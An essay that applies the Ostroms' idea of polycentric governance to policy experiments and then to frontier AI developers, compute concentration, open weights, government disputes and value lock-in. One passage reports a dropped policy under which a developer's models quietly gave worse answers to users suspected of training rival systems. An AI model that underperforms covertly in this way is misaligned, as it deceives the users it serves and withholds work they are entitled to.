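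These conservatives look more open-minded than the states in DellaVigna and Kim's data, perhaps because an official risks nothing by asking to read more about a zoning policy but might lose an election by voting for it in front of party activists. The experiment also tested only left-leaning policies, so it doesn't show whether liberals would be equally willing to learn from a conservative success.

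Politicians who learn from other countries may learn different things. Gilardi (2010) examined cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries. Left-wing governments responded more to evidence from other countries about how the cuts affected unemployment, while right-wing governments responded more to evidence about how the cuts affected the next election. Only the evidence about unemployment helps a government judge whether the policy worked.

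### Learning how to stay in power

The political scientist Jacob Grumbach takes this worry further in *Laboratories against Democracy* (2022). He argues that national parties now use the states they control to pursue national goals, and that a party can learn from a friendly state how to protect itself from voters. A legislature might redraw its districts so that a minority of votes wins a majority of seats, or make voting harder for people who tend to support the other party. If either tactic works, allies in other states can copy it.

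In a related article, *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach combined 51 indicators into an index of how democratic each state's elections were between 2000 and 2018. Republican control of a state government was followed by a large fall in this index. Close competition between the parties and the distance between their positions made little difference.

The result depends on which indicators one counts and how one weights them. Some restrictive laws have mattered less than either side expected. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, for example, found that strict voter identification laws did not reduce turnout. Gerrymandered districts are harder to dismiss because they change who wins.

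Grumbach's argument points to a gap in the theory of laboratories. Evidence can show that a new rule "works better", but officials and residents may want the rule to achieve different things. Legislators who test a district map can learn that it protects their seats and keep it for that reason. The map then makes it harder for voters to remove them if their other policies fail, which weakens the main way that residents correct a government's mistakes.

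### What happens when officials receive the evidence

In all the studies of adoption, researchers have to guess what officials knew. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, instead gave some officials evidence and compared them with other officials. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, an association of local governments.

In the first experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would improve test scores. The researchers gave each official lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some tickets for the results of a study. The officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. They valued large studies more than small ones, but did not prefer studies from countries as poor as Brazil to studies from the United States. On average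 they moved their estimates toward the study's result, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

The second experiment measured what municipalities did. The researchers invited about half of the 1,818 mayors at a convention, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Earlier trials had shown that such letters increase payment and cost very little. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the municipalities in the control group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

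This is some of the best evidence that officials will change a policy because they have seen research. It also shows that they may need a lot of help to do so. Nearly a third of the municipalities already used reminder letters, so the other mayors could have learned about them from their neighbors. Many learned of them only after an association they trusted presented the evidence in a session they had chosen to attend. A cheap letter that brings in money is also about the easiest reform to ask of a mayor. Hjort and colleagues note that part of the effect may have come from simply reminding mayors about unpaid taxes.

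American cities usually did not adopt what they had tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) covers 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioral research to improve how governments communicate with residents. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted what they tested, and found that they had in 27 percent of cases.

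The results of the trials had surprisingly little effect on which messages cities adopted. The economist Jason Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 percent of the messages that seemed to make things worse, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30 percent of those with a clear positive effect. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third to 38 percent in the top third. With only 73 trials, the study was too small to show whether that difference was real or due to chance.

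The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested a change to a message it already sent. A department that reworded its usual letter for a trial could easily keep the new wording the next year, whereas a new letter continued only if someone decided to keep sending it. The likely reason for the pattern is inertia. Cost does not explain it, because DellaVigna and colleagues also found it for electronic messages, where sending one more costs nothing. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results expected evidence to matter more than it did.

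These cities left most of the successful trials unused, even though they did not have to persuade a neighbor to share anything, wonder whether the results would apply locally, or overcome suspicion of the other party. Adding more centers of decision would produce more trials, but it would not make governments use the results.

### China's trials under a single center

China has run one of the largest programs of policy trials in history under a single ruling party, which makes it the hardest case for the view that experiments need many independent governments. Sebastian Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) describes the method. National leaders indicate a goal and let selected places try ways of reaching it. Officials report the results, and the leaders choose a model and extend it to the rest of the country, often writing the national law afterwards. Chinese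 officials call this moving "from point to surface".

Heilmann called the arrangement "experimentation under hierarchy". It is a form of delegated decentralization, since the center can stop any trial and decides which ones count. He still credited it with much of the success of China's economic reforms. Leaders could test markets in one city without first winning the general argument for markets, and officials who profited from the new businesses had a reason to support them. The method did much less for social services, where local officials had little to gain and residents had little power to demand improvement.

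Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examined how reliable the lessons from these trials were and found three problems. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started between 1980 and 2020, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

- The test sites were unusually promising. In the 2021 version of the study, Wang and Yang estimated that more than 80 percent of the experiments favored places that were more economically developed.
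- Local politicians put extra effort into making a trial succeed, and nobody could repeat that effort when the policy went nationwide.
- The central government did not fully allow for either of these when it interpreted the results.

A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a policy would raise incomes by 6 percent in each of 20 rich counties and by 1 percent in each of 80 poor ones, for an average of 2 percent across all counties. If the center tests it only in rich counties, it will see a gain of 6 percent. If officials there work hard enough to add another 2 points, it will see 8 percent, four times the average for all counties. The policy would still be an improvement, but the center might choose it over one that raises incomes by 3 percent everywhere. Poor counties would then gain 1 percent instead of 3.

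Vincent Ostrom argued that subordinates in a hierarchy tell their leaders what the leaders want to hear. Chinese local officials have a reason to do this when they report on policy trials, because they depend on their superiors for promotion and the results are used to judge them as well as the policy.

### Trials or independence

China and Britain's policy pilots both show that a country can try many policies without giving anyone independent authority. *Epistemic Aspects of Federal (and Non-Federal) Governance* reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that decentralization can help people experiment and learn but can also discourage both, and that where it does help, a central government can get the same benefit by lending out powers it can later take back. Federalism adds a risk because no higher government can correct a local government's errors on subjects where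 the local government has the final say.

A central government could choose test sites by lot, send auditors who do not answer to local officials, and publish the failures. Independent states have not solved the problems of unrepresentative test sites and biased reporting either. The states that adopt a policy first are probably those that expect the most from it, so their results may be as unrepresentative as those of China's richer counties. Governors who want higher office also have a strong incentive to make their programs look good.

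When China extends a policy nationwide, a poor county gets it whether or not it resembles the test sites. An American state can instead wait when it sees the same kind of flattering result, and a rival state can publish an unflattering one. This protects states less when they decide along party lines, as they increasingly do, but a state can still choose to use that protection.

Independence also affects which ideas get tested. One of China's most important experiments began in 1978, when farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their collective's land among households, although national policy forbade it. Provincial leaders protected household farming once they saw its results, and within a few years the central government had adopted it across the country. It spread so quickly because a powerful central government eventually approved it, and it might have ended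 just as quickly without that approval.

Trials seem to matter more than formal independence for discovering what works. Independence matters more for keeping reports honest, trying policies that leaders dislike, and refusing policies that don't suit local conditions. The Ostroms had good reason to doubt the reports a single center gets from its subordinates, but they were wrong if they thought that only systems with many centers could experiment.

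### Acting on climate without waiting for a treaty

No world government can order a trial of a climate policy and then extend it everywhere. In 2010, after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding treaty, Elinor Ostrom argued in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* that people need not wait for one, because many of the benefits of cutting emissions are local. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. She was disputing the usual theory, which predicted that hardly anyone would cut emissions without a global authority, since the whole world shares the benefit. In her view, households, cities, states and countries could start at once and learn from each other's attempts.

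She did not think that local action made a global agreement unnecessary, and she listed several ways local action could go wrong. Factories might move to places without rules, companies might claim credit for reductions that never happened, and some governments would still let others do the work.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative is a good test because it began in 2009 without a global treaty or a national law. A group of northeastern American states limited the carbon dioxide that their power plants could emit and made the plants buy permits. Emissions fell sharply, but a recession and cheap natural gas would have reduced them anyway. In a 2015 study, Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff tried to separate these causes and estimated that the region's emissions would have been 24 percent higher without the program. Harrison Fell and Maniloff later found that plants in nearby states outside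 the program had produced more electricity as a result, which offset part of the reduction. Both findings fit what Ostrom expected, which was that regional programs could reduce emissions but might also push some of them elsewhere.

The program is also a small example of governments learning from each other. The European Union had started its own permit market in 2005 and given most of the permits away, which brought power companies large windfall profits. The northeastern states had seen this and sold most of their permits at auction. Europe later moved its power companies to auctions too.

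The combined effect of all the local efforts is much harder to determine. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and agreed to review them regularly, which is closer to Ostrom's approach than the treaty that negotiators had sought in Copenhagen. Global emissions have still risen since 2010. They might have risen more without the local efforts, but nobody can observe that alternative. *Governing Climate Change* (2018), a collection edited by Andrew Jordan and colleagues, documents many new initiatives but much less evidence about their effects. One practical difficulty is that a city can easily count the bicycle lanes it has built, but it can compare its emissions with another city's only if both count the same sources in the same way.

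## Whether a few AI developers form a polycentric order

No world government supervises AI. A few companies build the most capable models, and two rival states, the United States and China, have the most power over those companies. This arrangement has several centers of decision, as a polycentric order does, but Vincent Ostrom did not think that was enough. He also asked whether newcomers could enter, whether the organizations acted independently, whether anyone enforced general rules among them, and whether people could later change those rules. Carlisle and Gruby added that the centers need ways to learn from each other's results.

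Competition between products differs from independent authority over rules. A hospital that dislikes one company's model can switch to another's, which pushes the companies to offer something better or cheaper. But switching gives the hospital no say in how fast they train their next models, what they tell outsiders about the dangers, or whether they let anyone download the models. A developer decides some of these matters itself and binds its customers through its usage policies. In both respects it is a center of decision, as long as no government can overrule it at will. Ten companies could sell competing models under rules set entirely by one ministry, and courts, legislatures and professional bodies could each keep real power over a company that dominated sales.

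### Who can reach the frontier

A frontier developer is an organization that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The research group Epoch AI compares models by combining many tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The eight-point gap between Google and Anthropic is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released less than nine months apart.

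Newcomers can still enter the field if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147, level with OpenAI's o3. xAI later became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Few others could do the same, because the full cost of training a new frontier model is now billions of dollars (Konwinski, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*).

Open-weight models offer a cheaper way to enter the field. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published, so users have more independence than they would with a subscription. The strongest of these models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter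 Large 4 model* (2026) reported that the French company had joined their developers in October. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured general capability. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry looked at cybersecurity in a separate Epoch AI comparison, which Mantell and Stewart report. *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026) gives a cybersecurity estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores.

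| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

A lag of a few months behind the leading developers matters little to a hospital choosing software. It matters more for authority over rules, because the leaders meet each new danger first and decide what to do about it before anyone else has a comparable model to study. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays the same, since six months will contain twice as much progress if models start to improve twice as fast.

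Computing capacity is much more unequal than model scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers had the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but not enough good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

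Ownership is concentrated within the United States too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest, but mostly from companies that build competing models.

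### Shared suppliers and investors

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns most of the computers it uses, so both depend on their suppliers, somewhat as Los Angeles's neighbors once depended on the city's aqueduct. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which is also one of Anthropic's closest rivals.

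The companies also share investors. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Both had already invested in OpenAI. There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* shows that about three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from chips it designed itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

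This doesn't prove that the suppliers control the developers. A cloud company that tried to dictate Anthropic's safety policy would risk losing an enormous customer, because Anthropic could turn to its other supplier. The developers are also trying to become less dependent, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips outright in 2026. The stronger reason for concern is that the developers could all fail together. A war over Taiwan would hurt every American developer at once, and investors who own parts of several developers may put similar pressure on all of them to earn back what they have spent.

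Chinese developers are less independent of American ones than they look. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, argues that they have stayed close to the frontier by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented outside China, and the outputs of American models as training data. In November the US government and American developers moved to block all three. Parekh suggests that the American lead may grow to nine months, from between three and six. Raschka's figure for Kimi is only 93 days, but the restrictions are too recent to have had much effect on models already released. Some Chinese developers train on Chinese chips, but Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western ones for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

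### Models that make the same mistakes

Even developers with separate suppliers and owners could build models that behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

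Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one. A badly worded question can also mislead models that have little else in common. Better models make fewer errors, and those that remain are likely to be on the hardest or most misleading questions. These explanations would reduce the worry about the models' design, but a user still couldn't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

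In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern where there is no correct answer. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed just two main clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. People might often use the same two metaphors, but 25 people from different countries would probably come up with a few more. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so researchers would need to repeat the studies with current models, preferably on decisions that officials make.

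This matters for government because agencies increasingly use these models. If two agencies use the same model, appealing from the first to the second may achieve as little as it did under the political boss Vincent Ostrom described, whose allies held both offices. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that wrongly refuses 100 out of 1,000 eligible applicants, and all 100 appeal. A reviewer with the same error rate but independent judgment would leave about 10 of them without benefits. If the appeals office uses the same model in the same way, it may leave all 100 without benefits. A different model that repeated half of the first model's mistakes would leave 50 without them.

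The comparison with a boss is imperfect. Officials owed the boss favors, whereas an agency owes the developer nothing and may legally switch models or ignore a model's advice. The developer may not know about the mistake or benefit from it. But voters could usually find out who the boss was, while an applicant may never learn that both offices used the same software. Switching can also cost more than it seems to. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) notes that when OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes. Switching would be even harder for an agency that has dismissed the staff who did the work by hand.

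### What outsiders can see

Polanyi's helpers could finish their jigsaw quickly because each could see what the others had done. Outsiders can see much of what AI models do once a company has released them. Hong, for example, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. But published tests can be poor guides. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight and judged one sound and three flawed, but had too little information to judge the other four.

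Work inside the companies is much harder to see. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

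Anthropic's reason is sensible. A developer that explains how it doubled its rate of progress may help a less careful rival do the same, whereas a town that publishes the results of a new ambulance system does no harm if its neighbors copy the system. But because of the redactions, other scientists cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion or find a mistake in it, as Danchev and colleagues did with published claims about drugs and genes.

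METR used its access to catch at least one error, concluding that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. A trusted examiner can therefore provide some of the correction that secrecy prevents, if the company grants access. Nobody can make the same comparison for a developer that refuses, so the public knows most about the problems of the companies that are most open.

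Konwinski argues that safety depends on error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly challenge assumptions. He wants a large public research effort with access to frontier models. The aviation analogy supports openness about accidents better than openness about everything, since aircraft makers keep designs secret. He also describes a case in which outside criticism worked. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its models could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, which they could do only because they had found out about it.

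More visibility will help less if people cannot understand what they see. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a future in which an AI system far more capable than people has a limited role in government. Courts, auditors and elections would all depend on people who can tell whether the system has done well. If nobody can, Rost argues, these seemingly separate checks weaken together. Current models are not in that position, though the people who oversee them already rely on other models to read most of their output.

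### Failures that do not stay local

Ostrom wanted the units of government to match the scale of the effects they deal with, and the argument for experiments assumes that a failed experiment does only local damage. But the effects of an AI model often reach well beyond the developer that makes decisions about it, and the damage from a failed model is often not local.

Software companies publish security fixes before the fixes reach every user, and an attacker can study a fix to work out what weakness it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI recently reported that GLM 5.3, working in a sealed test environment without human help, used this method to break into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The web pages it built could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. More than 200 million people use the browser. The researchers could not do the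 same with Chrome, although they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released this model, an American organization makes the browser, and the victims could be anywhere. No one government has authority over all of them. If Z.ai decided that the release had been a mistake, it could not recall the copies. But open weights also protect people against a single center, because no government or company can take the model away from everyone. Defenders can use the model too, and browser companies could deliver fixes faster, so the release may still do more good than harm. Still, it is hard to call the release a local experiment, because Z.ai made the decision for the whole world.

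### What one developer's pause achieves

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but would continue smaller-scale research. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

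The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A pause by one developer gains little time when others are close behind, because the danger arrives when the first developer reaches those capabilities. If the second-placed company is a week behind, a year-long pause by the leader postpones the danger by only a week.

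The pause may have benefits that the small number does not measure. Anthropic may use the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, which would be useful even if the pause gained no time. The 14-day wait is also the kind of trial the Ostroms valued, because one center is testing a rule that others might adopt. Institutions would learn from it only if Anthropic reported the wait's drawbacks and what it found, and other developers changed their practice as a result. The announcement is a few days old, so nobody knows yet whether they will.

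They have a good reason not to. Anthropic bears the burden of the trial, while a competitor can use the six weeks to catch up and then copy anything useful. Free-riding is worse here than in the ambulance example, where the towns that waited took nothing from the town that went first. Pasadena could sue the other groundwater pumpers and get limits that bound them all. Anthropic can limit itself, but it has no court in which to seek a limit on OpenAI, Google and Moonshot.

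### Who can overrule whom

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried) describes two disputes in 2026 that tested how much authority a developer has. In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, under terms that restricted their use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Early the next year the Pentagon asked to use the models for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American firm.

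Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the label in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. Overlapping jurisdictions gave the company more than one place to seek help, as Ostrom thought they should, but the courts issued contradictory rulings. In this case Anthropic acted as an independent center by keeping its rules, and it lost new military contracts as a result.

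Fried thinks the Pentagon had a serious argument. Words such as "autonomous weapon" are hard to define, and in a democracy elected leaders and courts normally decide what they mean. If every supplier has its own definition, an operation may satisfy one company's policy and violate another's. That variety could help people learn which restrictions work, but a commander will not want operations during a war to be used to compare them.

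The second dispute went worse for Anthropic. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It apologized for the disruption in a short notice, and the government did not publicly explain its technical reasons. A few weeks later, the government lifted the restrictions, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and let the government examine future models before their release.

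The order showed that the government can take away a developer's control over its own models, at least temporarily, so American developers are less independent than they seemed before June. American cities are similarly subject to their state legislatures, but under published laws that apply to all of them. An order to one company on a Friday evening, followed by a private agreement, is very different from Ostrom's general rules. Fried also describes an executive order of June 2 that requires all American developers to give the government early access to new models. That order is more general, but a president acting alone can revoke it.

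Foreign users had even less influence. An official French advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that Europe had learned how easily Washington could take away software that Europeans depended on. The United States and China share no binding rules on frontier AI that either could enforce against the other, so their relationship is closer to a balance of power than to a polycentric order.

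### Whether the rules could become permanent

Ostrom's last condition was that people can revise the rules when circumstances change. The philosopher William MacAskill fears that advanced AI could make this impossible. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes value lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change the prevailing values. In the past, values changed partly because rulers died, lost wars or failed to control what their successors believed. An AI system could be copied indefinitely and might never grow old. If the people in charge gave such systems their own values and enough power, those values might last as long as civilization.

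Locking in one set of values would be dangerous even if the people doing it meant well. MacAskill asks what would have happened if people had locked in the values of 250 years ago, when much of the world accepted slavery. They would have thought themselves enlightened. We probably have moral blind spots too, and we cannot list them.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out how lock-in might happen in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Their argument has roughly three steps:

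- Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of someone's values almost perfectly, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors in any of them. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its authors meant. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that understands those intentions and consult it about new cases.
- AI systems could do the institution's work, including its policing and defense. If one of them began to drift from the original values, others could detect this and restore it from an earlier copy.
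- An institution that faced no serious outside enemy could then survive for millions of years or more. This could happen if one power became dominant, or if the strongest powers agreed to set up such an institution together.

This argument is about what would be possible, and it assumes that developers can give an AI system precise values and keep them stable. They cannot do that reliably today. If they never learn to, the more pressing danger is that powerful systems will pursue aims nobody chose.

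Having many centers makes lock-in harder because each can resist the others, but the third step shows that lock-in is still possible. A handful of governments and companies could agree among themselves, and the fewer there are, the easier that would be. Rivalry could also make the danger worse if each side raced to dominate because it feared that the other would. A weaker kind of lock-in needs no agreement. If every company's models favor the same answers to moral questions, and people come to rely on those models, unusual views may slowly disappear.

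MacAskill's preferred alternative sounds a lot like the Ostroms' argument on a much larger scale. Societies would keep their options open, try different political systems, and let people move between them, so that better ideas could gradually win. MacAskill also noticed the awkward implication that people may have to make a few rules very hard to change, such as a ban on conquering one's neighbors, to keep everything else open to change. Ostrom had made a similar point about constitutions, which protect a government's critics only if the government cannot amend them by itself.

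### Whether there are already enough rivals

Someone could accept most of this evidence and still conclude that there are already enough independent centers of decision. The lead changes hands often. OpenAI and Anthropic passed or matched each other twice in the autumn of 2026, and Google was not far behind. Open-weight models can now do demanding work too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They also reported that Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled in late March. The events of June also showed that the largest developers are accountable to others.

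The market evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Brookings cites research that closed models still had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although that was before the open-weight releases of 2026. The lead changes quickly, which shows strong competition between products, and customers have clearly benefited. That competition may also be why each developer feels unable to slow down.

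Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes a better case for the plurality that already exists by applying Elinor Ostrom's work to AI and pointing to institutions outside the industry. A medical board can refuse to certify doctors who rely on a tool it considers unsafe, an insurer can charge those doctors more, and a public hospital can decline to buy the tool. Each has authority over part of the problem and can act without a developer's permission or a new law. Oncologists will also notice mistakes in cancer treatment that a general regulator would miss.

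One reader of the essay objected that Ostrom's fishers wanted the fish to survive, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars may want them to fail. Professions do protect their own incomes, but so do the other bodies in any polycentric order, and a patient or a court can challenge a medical board that goes too far. Cosmos Institute concedes a larger limitation, which is that these bodies govern how people use AI and cannot undo the concentration among those who produce it, however many bodies there are. A medical board can keep a model out of its members' clinics, but it cannot control how soon a developer trains the next one or whether Z.ai publishes the weights.

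## What would keep many centers of decision around a few AI developers

If a few companies keep building the most capable models, AI governance can be polycentric only if other bodies have real power over those companies. Different proposals would give that power to the people who use AI, communities that pool their data, competing private regulators, or the American states. Each would restore some, but not all, of the conditions that Vincent Ostrom and later researchers described.

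### Terms set by the people who use AI

Cosmos Institute favors an approach in which professional bodies, insurers and public buyers set their own terms for using AI. Suppose a society of oncologists decides that any model recommending treatment must report its accuracy separately for patients over 75. Hospitals write this rule into their contracts, and a malpractice insurer charges less to clinics that follow it. A developer that refuses will lose those customers. To keep them, it has to satisfy several bodies, which is harder than capturing one regulator.

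The proposal would restore independent centers that can act on what they learn. But each center's power depends on how much the developer needs its business, and a large company can easily do without one small hospital. Hospitals that buy together have more influence, but if they all make the same demands, they can't find out whether different demands would have worked better.

The proposal also suits medicine better than most kinds of work. Doctors need a license and usually carry malpractice insurance, but most programmers and office managers who use AI need neither. Cosmos Institute leaves limits on dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights to governments.

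### Data, computing and models held in common

Customers can refuse a product, but they cannot write the developer's rules. In a commons, the people who use a resource also govern it, as did the fishers and irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies attempts to govern AI this way by what people share (data, computing, models, knowledge or energy) and by how they apply Ostrom's eight design principles.

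In a data cooperative, members own the organization that manages their data. A data trust instead has a trustee who must act in the interests of the people the data describe. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without sharing their patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them. In the BigScience project, researchers trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer.

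A dataset needs governing even though copying it does not use it up. People have to check it, document it, store it and defend its license. If everyone copies the data and nobody does this work, the dataset gets worse.

A commons helps newcomers enter and lets members revise the rules. Its limits, according to Garrido-Merchán, include free-riding and "openwashing", which means calling a system open while withholding what people need to study or change it. Computing power is probably the most serious limit, because two groups cannot use the same chip at the same moment and a community cannot easily raise billions of dollars to buy more. Cosmos Institute adds that somebody must set technical standards and settle disputes between communities. It doubts that the people who attend community meetings are typical of those AI affects, since many attendees are activists and academics.

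Commons therefore look more promising for data and tests than for frontier models. A group of hospitals could collect difficult cases, keep them secret from developers, and test every new model on them. The hospitals could then compare models without relying on the developers' tests, and the whole project would cost far less than training a model.

### Ways to leave a supplier

Open weights, public computing and easier switching all make a user's threat to leave a developer more credible. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or a government orders it to stop serving foreigners. Public computing programs, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe, help people who could not otherwise afford to run or study large models. Standard ways of connecting software to a model make it easier to replace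 one model with another.

A right to switch suppliers does little for a hospital that has not prepared to use it. The hospital would need its own test cases, a second model that it tries regularly, and staff who can work without either model. Each hospital has a reason to spend too little on these preparations, because the threat of losing customers makes a supplier treat all of them better, including those that could not leave. A public buyer could require its hospitals to have a working alternative and could pay for it.

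These measures give customers no say over what a developer trains next. Public computing can also make its users dependent on one agency if that agency decides who may use it.

### Private regulators that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. A government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would check their results and could revoke their licenses.

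The proposal to let AI developers choose among several regulators resembles the Lakewood arrangement, in which a city decided what policing it wanted and hired someone else to provide it. The proposal would restore several centers of decision, each making its own rules within general ones, and different regulators could try different methods. But a developer that chooses its regulator may prefer a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed.

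The government could revoke a lenient regulator's license, but only if it noticed the leniency, which is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose lax rules raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Ten years would still have a 90 percent chance of passing without one, compared with 99 percent under the stricter rules. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of which regulator was better, so the government would also have to inspect their methods.

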